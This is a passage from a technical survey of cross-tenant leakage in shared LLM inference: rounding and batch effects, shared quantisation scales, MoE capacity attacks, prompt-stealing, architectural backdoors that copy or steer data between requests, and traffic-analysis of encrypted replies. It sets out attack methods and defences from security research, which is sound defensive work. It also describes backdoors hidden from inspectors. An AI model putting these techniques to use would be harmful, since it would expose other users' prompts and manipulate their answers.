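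In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that such differences come mainly from changes in batch size, not from GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets identical results every time, and an engine that receives the same set of requests returns the same answers. But users do not control who else is using the service, so the batch size varies unpredictably for them.

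The company asked the model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the temperature set to zero so that the model would always choose the highest-scoring token. The answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. The next token began Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other 8.

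Small rounding differences change a token only when the two best candidates are almost tied, which is rare. After one token changes, the model continues from different text and the answers diverge, which can affect whether an answer is right. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

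### What rounding can reveal

Rounding differences reveal little about other users' text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that these differences come from the order in which the GPU adds up a token's own numbers. Numbers from other users' requests never enter the sum. An attacker might learn something about how busy the server is, but different texts of the same length from another user would normally have the same effect.

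So far, researchers have used rounding to learn about the service itself. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) identified the engine, the attention software and the type of GPU from prompts and answers alone.

The prefix cache may allow a more serious leak. Xin and colleagues note that a cache hit can also change how the GPU groups a request's additions. In principle, an attacker could therefore recognise a hit from a small change in the answer, even if the service hid the time saved. Xin and colleagues were studying reproducible answers and did not test this attack. The possibility is one reason Sun and Xiao's lockstep construction requires batch-invariant kernels.

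### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A batch-invariant kernel always adds a request's numbers in the same order. A standard attention kernel might divide 1,000 cached tokens into four equal parts on a quiet server and fewer parts on a busy one. The kernel that Thinking Machines Lab proposed always uses parts of 256 tokens, so it divides the same text into three parts of 256 and one of 232 whether the server is quiet or busy. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

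Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't always use the fastest method for each batch. In another test by Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel, though the company had not put much effort into speed. Zhao and colleagues later found that batch-invariant kernels reduced throughput by up to 74%.

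One tenant's request for a reproducible answer can also slow down tenants who never asked for one. Gond and colleagues ran ten ordinary requests together and got a total of 845 tokens per second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931. When the eleventh request instead needed a reproducible answer, the engine had to use batch-invariant kernels for all the requests, and throughput fell to 415.

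Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the cost:

- LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with the fast kernels and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size before releasing them. If a token differs, the engine goes back and continues from the last one that matched. Only requests that need reproducible answers pay for this, but a service that wanted to isolate all its tenants would have to apply it to all of them. The extra work after a mismatch could also show up in the timing of the answer.
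- CoRun processes each prompt alone and then fills every decode batch up to the same size with dummy entries. The GPU always sees the same batch size in decode, so it can use fast kernels without changing the order of the additions.
- Detent keeps many of the fast kernels but stops the engine from choosing between them according to the batch. It makes the choices in advance, based on the traffic the operator expects.

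| Method | What the test measured | Compared with the engine's normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's improved version | Time for 1,000 short answers | 1.6 times |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Latency per output token, two models on four H100 GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 times |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Same | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
| Detent | Same | 1.04 to 1.17 times |
| CoRun | Time for one decode step with 32 requests | 1.7 times |

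The figures for vLLM, SGLang and Detent come from Xin and colleagues, who developed Detent and tuned it separately for each load. Detent was another 1% to 3% slower when one setting was used for all loads of a given type. With a setting tuned for the wrong type of traffic, it could take more than four times as long.

vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, but it is still in beta and operators have to turn it on, according to the engine's current documentation, *Batch Invariance*. The mode supports NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, and the developers have tested it on several large mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. Sun and Xiao treated version 0.26 as lacking batch-invariant execution, but Xin and colleagues tested a batch-invariant mode in version 0.26.0.

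The batch-invariant mode has not always worked as intended. In *Batch-invariance* (2025), Yang, In and Zhang tested the first version and found that none of their small models was batch-invariant. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a later failure on NVIDIA L4 GPUs. Operators who depend on the mode should therefore test it with their own model and hardware. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's equivalent, which builds on the work of Thinking Machines Lab.

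Batch-invariant kernels solve only the rounding problem. Xin and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes each answer depends mathematically only on its own request. Some models and settings break this assumption, so changing the other requests in the batch would change the answer even on a computer with unlimited precision.

### A number scale shared by the whole batch

Quantisation saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit format can represent only a few hundred different values, and a scale sets how far apart they are. With dynamic quantisation, the engine calculates the scale while the model is running, from the numbers being processed. If the whole batch shares one scale, a single large number in one request makes the stored values less precise for every request.

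Suppose the format has whole-number steps from −127 to 127 and the largest number in the batch is $m$. The size of a step is

$$s = \frac{m}{127}$$

and the engine stores a number $x$ as the nearest multiple of $s$. Bob's request contains the value 0.10. If the largest number in the batch is 2, each step is about 0.0157, and

$$\frac{0.10}{0.0157} \approx 6.35$$

The engine rounds this to 6 steps, or about 0.094. If Alice's request then raises the maximum to 20, each step is about 0.157, and

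$$\frac{0.10}{0.157} \approx 0.635$$

The engine rounds this to 1 step, so it now stores Bob's value as about 0.157. Bob sent the same request both times, but Alice's request made one of his numbers two-thirds larger.

An attacker in Bob's position can use such changes to infer the other user's text. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues did this in *Quantamination* (2026) with batches of two, where each decode step processed one token from the attacker and one from the victim. The attacker recorded the log probability of their own next token, which measures the model's confidence in that token and which some services return with the answer. They then ran the same model on their own computer, pairing their text with each candidate for the victim's token in turn. When a candidate reproduced the recorded number to within a millionth, they took it as the victim's token and moved on to the victim's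 next token.

| Model | Type of secret text | Attempts finished, out of 100 | Tokens recovered in those | Average guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories-1M | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories-1M | News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia-70M | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

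The researchers stopped each attempt after four hours. TinyStories-1M was trained only on simple stories, so it was bad at proposing likely tokens for Wikipedia or news text, and most of those attempts ran out of time. If the model is open, as the tested models were, the attacker can share a batch with the victim once and then test all the guesses on their own hardware. For a closed model, the attacker has to send every guess to the service and needs batches that contain only their own requests.

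Foerster and colleagues also attacked models that recognise handwritten digits. An attacker who chose their own image carefully identified the victim's image in all ten attempts on each model, provided it was in a public collection of 10,000. When the exact image was missing from the collection, the attacker could barely tell which digit it showed. Accuracy was 16% on the most vulnerable model, compared with 10% for guessing.

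These results show that the leak contains enough information to recover text, but the test conditions were far from those of a commercial service. The largest language model had 135 million parameters, and the secrets were at most 20 tokens long. In a larger batch, the attacker would have to fill every place except the victim's, and the service would have to return log probabilities. Rounding noise is another obstacle, because the attack needs log probabilities to match to within a millionth. When the researchers sent the same short prompt to a commercial Llama model 20 times at temperature zero, the log probabilities varied noticeably. An operator who removed the rounding noise but kept the shared scale would make the attack easier.

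The fix is to calculate a separate scale for each token, so that other tokens, including those from other users, cannot influence it. Foerster and colleagues point out that this is also more accurate and can be faster, because the GPU does not have to search the whole batch for the largest number. The main language-model engines already do this for 8-bit integers.

The leak is more likely with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. According to Foerster and colleagues, the whole batch shares one scale by default in vLLM's online FP8 mode, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, and can do so optionally in SGLang. An older vLLM guide describes the same behaviour. The current guide, *Online Quantization*, describes an exception for some NVIDIA GPUs, including the Hopper generation that many services use. On these GPUs, vLLM gives each token its own scale in the model's linear layers. Expert layers have separate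 settings, so the exception may not cover them. Operators can also choose a mode in which each scale covers only 128 numbers from one token.

### Limited places at each expert

The router in a mixture-of-experts model scores how well each expert suits each token. Tokens often prefer the same experts, which then have too much work while others sit idle. Some models therefore limit the number of tokens that each expert accepts from a batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula for this limit:

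$$\text{places per expert} = \text{round}\left(\frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}\right)$$

The batch has $B$ requests of $T$ tokens each, the router sends each token to $k$ of the $n$ experts, and $C$ sets each expert's capacity relative to the average load. With two requests of two tokens, two experts, one expert per token and $C = 1$, each expert has room for two tokens.

Suppose that both of Bob's tokens prefer expert 1 and that Alice's request comes first in the batch:

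| Alice's tokens prefer | Expert 1 processes | Expert 2 processes | Effect on Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | Both of Bob's tokens | Both of Alice's tokens | None |
| Expert 1 | Both of Alice's tokens | Nothing | His tokens skip the expert |

When a token's expert is full, the token passes to the next layer without that expert's output, so Bob still gets an answer, but it may be worse.

Hayes and colleagues used this to make a model answer another user's prompt incorrectly. The target was the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=" in a batch of eight, and the attacker controlled the other seven requests. They changed those seven at random and kept the changes that made the correct answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, and a token from the target prompt lost its place there. The model's most likely answer then changed from "2" to "1".

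The model was Mixtral-8x7B, but the researchers had to modify it first. The original has no limit on places, and the attack failed against it. They gave each expert 38 places for a batch of 96 tokens. The average load was

$$\frac{2 \times 96}{8} = 24$$

tokens per expert, so each expert had room for about 1.6 times the average. With twice the average, the attack no longer worked. The attacker also had to put the target last in the batch. When it came first, the attack failed.

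The same malicious requests caused an error in one of two similar sums the researchers tried afterwards. This suggests that an attacker could disrupt a certain kind of question without knowing its exact wording, but two examples are very little evidence. The correct answer to "1+1" was also unusually easy to change, because the model gave "2" a probability of only 25.9% before the attack.

### Recovering a neighbour's message

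Competition for places can also reveal what a neighbour wrote. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) attacked expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. If two tokens tie for the last place, the one that comes first in the batch gets it.

A correct guess creates such a tie. Suppose Bob's message begins with "he" and the attacker wants to know the next letter. The attacker sends "he" followed by a guessed letter, along with other requests that fill all but one of an expert's places. They run the batch twice, once with their guess before Bob's message and once with it after.

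If the guess is right, its token has the same score as Bob's, and whichever comes first in the batch gets the last place. The attacker's own output therefore changes when the order changes. If the guess is wrong, the token with the higher score gets the place in either order, so the output stays the same and the attacker tries another letter.

The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages and 4,833 of their 4,838 tokens. It took about 100 queries to the target model per token. An attacker who had already guessed the whole message could check the guess with two queries.

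The conditions were extremely favourable to the attacker. The secrets were common English words of up to 11 characters, and each token was a single character, with only 27 to choose from. The researchers used only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its routing rule with expert choice, and rounded some of the model's values to five digits to create exact ties. The attacker needed a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and a victim whose message repeatedly appeared in the same batch.

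The attacker also had to work out which experts had processed each token, because this determines how a change in the output should be read. With eight experts in each of two layers, there are

$$2^{2 \times 8} = 65{,}536$$

combinations. Each further layer multiplies this by 256, so the method quickly becomes impossible for a complete model. Yona and colleagues suggest ways around this, such as attacking the last layer instead of the first, but they describe their attack as infeasible against real systems at present.

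### Do current models still limit places?

Many current language models do not meet the assumptions of either attack. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek-AI presented in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), never drops tokens in training or inference. According to *DeepSeek V3*, an online guide to the model, its load is balanced well enough that it doesn't need to drop them. Mixtral also has no limit on the number of tokens per expert, as Hayes and colleagues confirmed.

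Engines can also handle popular experts by spreading the work over several copies of an expert on different GPUs, as LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes for SGLang. A tenant who floods one expert may then slow down other tenants' requests, but does not cause their tokens to be dropped. Programs on the same machine may still be able to learn which experts were chosen through shared hardware, as *MoEcho* demonstrated.

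*Capacity Overflow* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models for images still typically have a strict limit on how many tokens each expert can process, which grows with the batch size. It shows how a model's supplier could use this limit to hide a backdoor, a secret malicious behaviour. One expert cancels the behaviour, but when that expert is full, some tokens skip it and the behaviour appears. An inspector who tests the model with enough room at every expert would find nothing wrong.

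Limits on how many tokens each expert accepts could also return to language models, since a single overloaded expert can delay the whole batch. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes dropping the excess tokens to reduce this delay. An operator who did this in batches shared by several tenants would recreate the dependence between requests that Hayes and colleagues exploited. Outsiders usually cannot check how closed models route their tokens.

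For operators who want to keep the limit, Hayes and colleagues suggest putting requests in random order, giving each expert more capacity, or choosing experts partly at random. Each stopped their attack, but none is guaranteed to stop a better attack. Requests stop affecting each other this way only if the model has no limit or applies it separately to each tenant.

### Models altered to copy data between requests

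A supplier can also deliberately build a connection between requests into a model's architecture, the sequence of operations that uses its weights. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, added a few operations that detect a secret phrase at the start of a prompt. When the phrase appears, the model moves data between positions in the batch. Otherwise, it works normally.

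In the "get" version, the attacker receives the answer meant for another user, who notices nothing, while in the "set" version that user receives the attacker's answer. Both work every time because they only copy data. They cannot copy the victim's original prompt because the model has already converted it into other numbers by the time the backdoor acts.

A "steer" version gets around this by shifting the model's internal values so that it repeats the victim's prompt in its answer. The researchers tested this on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. At the best layer, the prompt appeared in 88% to 100% of the answers, compared with 5% to 8% without the attack. The researchers could also make the models refuse a request or threaten to report the user to a security team.

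The attacker needs no access to the service beyond an ordinary account, but someone must have altered the model before the operator installed it. Küchler and colleagues think this is most likely when third parties convert models to other formats or share modified versions online. The attacker cannot choose the victim, because the service assigns requests to batches.

Scanning a model file for malicious code would not reliably find this backdoor, since copying numbers is a normal part of a model's work. The researchers instead built a tool that follows each user's data through the architecture. It gives every user a number and attaches two labels to each value in the model: the lowest and the highest number of any user who may have influenced it. When an operation combines two values, the tool combines their labels:

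$$(a_{\min}, a_{\max}) \star (b_{\min}, b_{\max}) = \big(\min(a_{\min}, b_{\min}),\ \max(a_{\max}, b_{\max})\big)$$

Suppose Alice is user 1, Bob is user 2 and Carol is user 3. Bob's input starts with the labels (2, 2). Multiplying it by one of the model's weights leaves the labels unchanged, because weights belong to no user. If an operation adds Alice's data to Carol's, the result has the labels (1, 3), which differ because the value depends on more than one user. Later operations can only lower the first label or raise the second, so the labels of any value computed from this result will also differ.

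At the end, Bob's output must have the labels (2, 2). The labels (1, 3) would mean that the output mixes data from different users, and (1, 1) would mean that Bob was about to receive Alice's data. If every output has the right labels, the tool has proved noninterference for the model's architecture, which means that no user's input can change another user's output through the operations in the file.

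The researchers applied the tool to 1,680 public model files in ONNX, a format that describes a model as a fixed sequence of operations. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269. All of these leaks came from an ONNX operation for dynamic quantisation that finds the smallest and largest numbers in the whole batch. None came from a deliberate backdoor. In the example above, the quantisation operation would give the shared scale the labels (1, 3), and every value that depends on the scale would inherit them.

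The other 1,050 files received neither verdict. The tool could not analyse files when information was missing about the exact size of all the data, which part belonged to which user or how each operation passes on labels. The researchers had also selected 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the models, so the 269 leaks do not show how common the problem is among models in general. A leak here means that one user's data can influence another's output. Küchler and colleagues thought this influence might be difficult to exploit, but *Quantamination* later showed that it can be enough to recover text from small models.

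A proof of safety assumes that the server and the software that translates the model for the GPU work correctly. It does not cover timing, nor does it rule out rounding differences, because the tool follows the operations in the model file, not the order in which a GPU performs additions. Each proof applies to one set of input sizes, so a backdoor that appears only at a different batch size could go undetected. Operators therefore have to check every size they use, and each check can take up to 30 minutes on a 32-core server. The tool cannot yet analyse models whose sequence of operations is decided while they run.

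## What encrypted replies reveal through timing and size

A network eavesdropper can observe only the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets. Unlike an attacker who must get into a batch to interfere with another user's request, the eavesdropper shares no chip, cache or batch with the victim. Cache attacks mostly use the delay before the first token, while the eavesdropper also studies the packets that follow.

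### Why encryption leaves lengths visible

Web services encrypt traffic with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. As McDonald and Bar Or explain in *Whisper Leak* (2025), modern TLS ciphers scramble a message but keep its length, apart from a small constant $C$:

$$\text{size(encrypted)} = \text{size(original)} + C$$

TLS does not hide when a packet leaves the server either. This reveals little if a whole answer arrives at once, but with a streamed answer the eavesdropper may see a separate packet for every token. For a short sentence, the sizes would show these lengths, counting the space before each word:

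| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Some services wrap each token in a fixed amount of other data, which the attacker can subtract. Others resend the whole answer so far with every new token, so the growth from one message to the next gives the new token's length.

### From token lengths to text

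In March 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, reported this leak in 11 services from nine companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Cloudflare. Turning the lengths back into text is the hard part. If a sentence has one blank for a four-letter noun and another for a five-letter noun, English offers at least 880 and 905 candidates, and so

$$880 \times 905 = 796{,}400$$

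grammatical sentences.

The researchers treated the problem as translation, training two language models on a large collection of GPT-4 answers to turn sequences of token lengths into English. One-character tokens are almost always punctuation, so the researchers used them to split each answer into roughly sentence-sized pieces. One model guessed the first piece, and the other guessed each later piece using the previous guess as context. The attack was easier because AI assistants start many answers with the same stock phrases.

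| Part of the answer | Topic judged correct | Very similar meaning | Every character correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening piece | 54.5% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Whole answer | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

The paper's headline figures, 29% of answers reconstructed and 55% of topics identified, therefore describe the opening piece. (*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites 27% and 53% for the same attack.) The test for a correct topic was also loose, accepting a guess about foods that help with "weight loss and inflammation" when the real answer concerned "mental focus and productivity". An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about food, but not what the food was meant to help with.

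These results came from 10,000 stored answers with perfect length measurements. On traffic captured from live services, the attack correctly identified the topic of the opening piece in 38% of cases for ChatGPT in a browser and 41% for Microsoft's Copilot. The rate was 18% for OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs. At busier times, when the services grouped more tokens together, Copilot's rate fell to 30%.

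Weiss and colleagues suggested adding random padding, sending tokens in groups, or sending the whole answer at once. In March 2024, Cloudflare began padding each streamed token with a string of random length.

### How speculative decoding shapes the traffic

Padding each token does not hide how many tokens arrive together, and that number can depend on what the model is writing. The cause is speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers:

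1. A small, fast "draft" model proposes the next few tokens, for example five.
2. The large model checks all five in a single pass. This takes little longer than producing one token, because the model processes them in parallel, as in prefill.
3. The large model keeps the proposals up to the first one it disagrees with and puts its own token there.
4. The server sends the resulting tokens, and the draft model continues from that point.

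Suppose each word is one token and the draft model proposes "Take one tablet of aspirin", but the large model would end it with "zolpidem". The large model keeps the first four words and replaces the fifth, so one step produces five words. If it had rejected "Take", the step would have produced only one. Predictable passages therefore arrive in large groups of tokens, and surprising ones arrive a token at a time. Some versions have no draft model and take their proposals from earlier text or a stored collection.

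Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used the resulting changes in speed to infer conversation topics. On open-source systems with five such methods, they could distinguish conversations about medical advice from conversations about coding 89.5% to 99.8% of the time after several exchanges. On the ChatGPT website, they reached 79% accuracy with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o from a single answer, where guessing would give 50%. About half the time, they also identified which of ten languages the user was writing in.

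Against Claude 3 Opus, the attack at first chose correctly between two known prompts in only 60% of cases, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Each token came in a wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. Correcting for this raised accuracy to 100%. Timing patterns can go out of date. An attack trained on GPT-3.5 worked for weeks and then suddenly did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

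An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can also test guesses about what the prompt contains. Carlini and Nasr considered an app that sends a user's private text to another company's model. The app's maker can insert a question but cannot read the answer. They hid a number from 1 to 1,000 in the prompt and asked, in deliberately awkward wording, whether it began with a certain digit. The draft model always proposed "no". If the true answer was "yes", the large model usually rejected the proposal and the next token came late. On an open-source system they ran themselves, this timing correctly showed whether the number began with that digit 97.2% of the time.

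### Packet sizes are steadier than timing

Other tenants' requests slow a server down unpredictably, which disturbs timing but not the number of tokens in a packet. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) therefore measured packet sizes in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. They recorded the packets for 50 medical questions up to 30 times each and trained a classifier on the patterns to identify which question a new answer belonged to. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random and the patterns less repeatable.

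| Speculation method | Source of the proposals | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | At temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Stored conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | Small draft model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | The model's own earlier output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE, on a remote vLLM server | The model's internal values | 77.6% | 24% |

The EAGLE test is the most realistic because the traffic crossed more than 1,500 miles of network. Timing alone reached only 14.4% in that test, and 6.4% under simulated heavy server load.

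In all four tests, however, the attacker already had the exact list of questions. When the victim rephrased them, the attacker's best accuracy was 40% for REST and about 20% for BiLD and LADE. In another test, the attacker trained on a separate list of common diseases and had to name one with symptoms similar to those of the disease in the victim's question. It succeeded 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing.

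REST can also leak its stored text to an ordinary customer, with no eavesdropping. The customer watches which of their own tokens arrive in groups. Any group that REST proposed correctly must appear in the stored text, so if an operator fills the store with users' conversations, other customers can extract pieces of them. Wei and colleagues collected about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 public conversations. They recommend filling such a store only with public data.

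### Picking out one topic among thousands

A government or internet provider may not need the text of a conversation if it can find out who is discussing a forbidden subject. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether encrypted traffic reveals a conversation's topic, using 28 commercial models and one target topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question, asked each 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sequence of packet sizes and times, then tested them on wordings the classifiers had not seen.

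The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every target conversation above all other conversations. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 models. Sizes alone were usually enough. The best scores were 82% to 84% on Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% on Amazon's Nova models.

Precision, the share of flagged conversations that really concern the topic, matters more to someone monitoring a large population. McDonald and Bar Or projected it for a world in which there are 10,000 other conversations for each one about the target topic. If the classifier finds a share $r$ of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others,

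$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000\,f}$$

For 17 models, the classifier's reported precision was 100% when it found a fifth of the target conversations. For eight of those models, precision was still 100% when it found half.

The evidence for these perfect scores is thin. For four models, the projected precision at $r = 0.5$ is 10.5%, which is what the formula gives for a single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions:

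$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 10{,}000/2{,}340} \approx 10.5\%$$

So "100%" apparently means no false alarms in a test of roughly that size. A true false-alarm rate of 0.13% would still be compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a classifier that finds a fifth of the targets would have a precision of

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 13} \approx 1.5\%$$

The real figure could be anywhere between the two. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading because they extrapolated from a much smaller test. They also used a program to send separate, single questions. Long conversations might reveal more, but the variety of real traffic might confuse the classifier.

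The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, all after the researchers had collected their main results. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding like Cloudflare's. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

### Guessing both sides of a conversation

A classifier can identify a reply's topic from a coarse pattern of sizes and timings because it only has to choose from a list of labels. Recovering the text is harder because there are far more possible sentences, so the attacker needs more detailed measurements or a good idea of what the reply will say. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) learned what to expect by studying the target application beforehand.

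The attacker uses the same application as the victim, sends it many questions and stores each conversation with its packet pattern. The attacker then records the victim's traffic and looks up the stored patterns most similar to it. A language model writes an answer that resembles those in the matching conversations and fits the victim's packet sizes. Another model predicts the question that would have led to that answer, and the process repeats with the improved guess.

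Zhang and colleagues report recovering an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation with medical and legal applications. That does not mean 70% of the words. They aimed for guesses at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, which can still get a diagnosis or a name wrong. The method is better suited to specialised applications, where many users ask similar things, than to a general chatbot.

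They also surveyed seven common ways of building such applications and found full protection in only one. Cloudflare padded all its traffic, but OpenAI and others padded only their web chatbots. Companies that build on someone else's model often cannot add padding, because that requires changes to the streaming protocol. McDonald and Bar Or describe OpenAI differently, citing a change to its software for developers as an example of the new padding. The survey may predate that change.

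### What padding, grouping and delays cost

| Defence | Attack tested | Result without and with the defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding, as Microsoft deployed it | Whisper Leak on GPT-4o mini | Score of 97.5%, then 92.9% | Not reported |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | 50 medical questions, REST | Accuracy of 100%, then 27% | 8.2 times as much text data |
| Every packet padded to 1,024 bytes | Same | 100%, then 2% (guessing) | 230 times as much text data |
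| Groups of 5 tokens | Whisper Leak on GPT-4o mini | Score of 98.2%, then 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Tokens from 20 steps sent together | 50 medical questions, REST | 100%, then 52% at best | Longer jumps |
| Dummy packets at random times | Whisper Leak on GPT-4o mini | Score of 98.1%, then 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |

GPT-4o mini and REST were among the hardest cases to protect. In simulations by McDonald and Bar Or, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most other models. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent more than four tokens at a time, and the attack still identified the target topic on them. Microsoft's padding lowered the attack's score by less than five points, but the researchers believe this makes the attack impractical for now, because finding a rare topic requires an almost perfect classifier.

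Random padding is weaker against an attacker who can observe the same message repeatedly. Sun and Xiao point to BREACH, an older attack on encrypted web traffic, in which repeated requests let the attacker average out the random padding.

Packet size and timing often carry the same information, so hiding one may not be enough. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models on their own server and sorted the prompts into six categories, such as coding and summarising. A classifier using the answers' packets chose the right category 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It was still right 59% of the time without packet sizes and 60% without timing. This is only indirect evidence about defences, because the researchers removed data from the classifier and did not change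 the traffic. For example, the classifier could still use total volume after they removed packet sizes, but real padding would have changed the volume too.

The researchers also tested groups of AI agents working together on one of ten kinds of task. Even with all measurements of size and volume removed, the classifier could identify the task from the timing of the agents' calls to the model 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. As in the first test, the classifier had to choose from a fixed list, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could tell where each exchange began and ended. On a real network, the attacker would also encounter categories and models missing from the training data.

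Fixed packet sizes are less expensive than the factor of 230 suggests. That figure counts only the text, about 4.5 bytes per packet. If each packet also carries 150 bytes of wrapper, as Claude's did for each token, the increase is

$$\frac{150 + 1{,}024}{150 + 4.5} \approx 7.6$$

times. At 100 packets per second, the stream would need less than one megabit per second, which is little for one user but adds up for a service with millions.

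The server can also hide timing by sending a packet at fixed intervals, with dummy data if no token is ready. Carlini and Nasr calculated that an interval of 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but raise bandwidth by 50% to 300%. At 80 milliseconds, the extra bandwidth would fall below 10%, and each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later. If all packets also have the same size, the eavesdropper can no longer see token lengths or the groups of tokens that speculative decoding produces.

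The eavesdropper can still see when the stream ends and so estimate the answer's length. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier research in which the number of tokens in an answer revealed the target language of a translation. To hide the length, a service would have to extend every stream to one of a few standard lengths. Sending the complete answer in one piece would still reveal its size unless the service padded it. It would also make a user wait ten seconds for the first word of a 500-token answer if the model writes 50 tokens per second.

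## Hardware enclaves: what they isolate and what they do not

Encryption and padding protect a request only on its way to the service. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the machine can read the request once it arrives. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the inference engine in an enclave, which should keep out even the machine's operator.

### How a prompt reaches an enclave

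An enclave for inference usually combines a protected virtual machine with a protected GPU. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect the virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode protects the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the system also encrypts the links between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs.

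Customers can't see whether the operator has turned any of this on. They rely on attestation, a signed proof of which software is running:

1. The operator starts the virtual machine. As it loads, the processor computes a measurement, which is a hash of the software.
2. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that the chip maker has certified. The GPU signs a report about itself.
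3. The customer's program checks both signatures and compares the measurement with the one published for the service's code.
4. If everything matches, the program encrypts the prompt so that only the software inside the enclave can decrypt it.
5. A small program inside the enclave decrypts the prompt, passes it to the engine and encrypts the answer.

If the operator adds a line to the engine that saves every prompt, the measurement changes, so the check in step 3 fails and the customer's program sends nothing.

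The same check can protect a model. The owner uploads encrypted weights, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a machine with a valid attestation report. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes this order, with attestation before access to the data or model.

Sources disagree about whether data in the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid say it is, while *SpliTEE* (2026) notes that some sources assume it is not. If it is unencrypted, secrecy depends on the GPU blocking outside access to its memory.

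### The slowdown on current GPUs

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on a Google Cloud machine with and without confidential mode. The time to first token rose by 22% for a model of 7 billion parameters and by 28% for one of 30 billion. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but these are percentages of the lower, confidential figure. As a share of normal throughput, the smaller model lost

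$$\frac{1458.65 - 1239.26}{1458.65} \approx 15\%$$

and the larger one about 17%. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, had measured losses of only 4% to 8% on the same type of GPU, with the smallest losses for large batches and long inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on the newer H200.

Software probably explains much of the spread. In tests on B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that the calculations themselves ran at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delay came mainly from communication. Each command to start a kernel took about 12 microseconds longer because it passed through an encrypted channel. One step of their test program started 181 kernels, which adds

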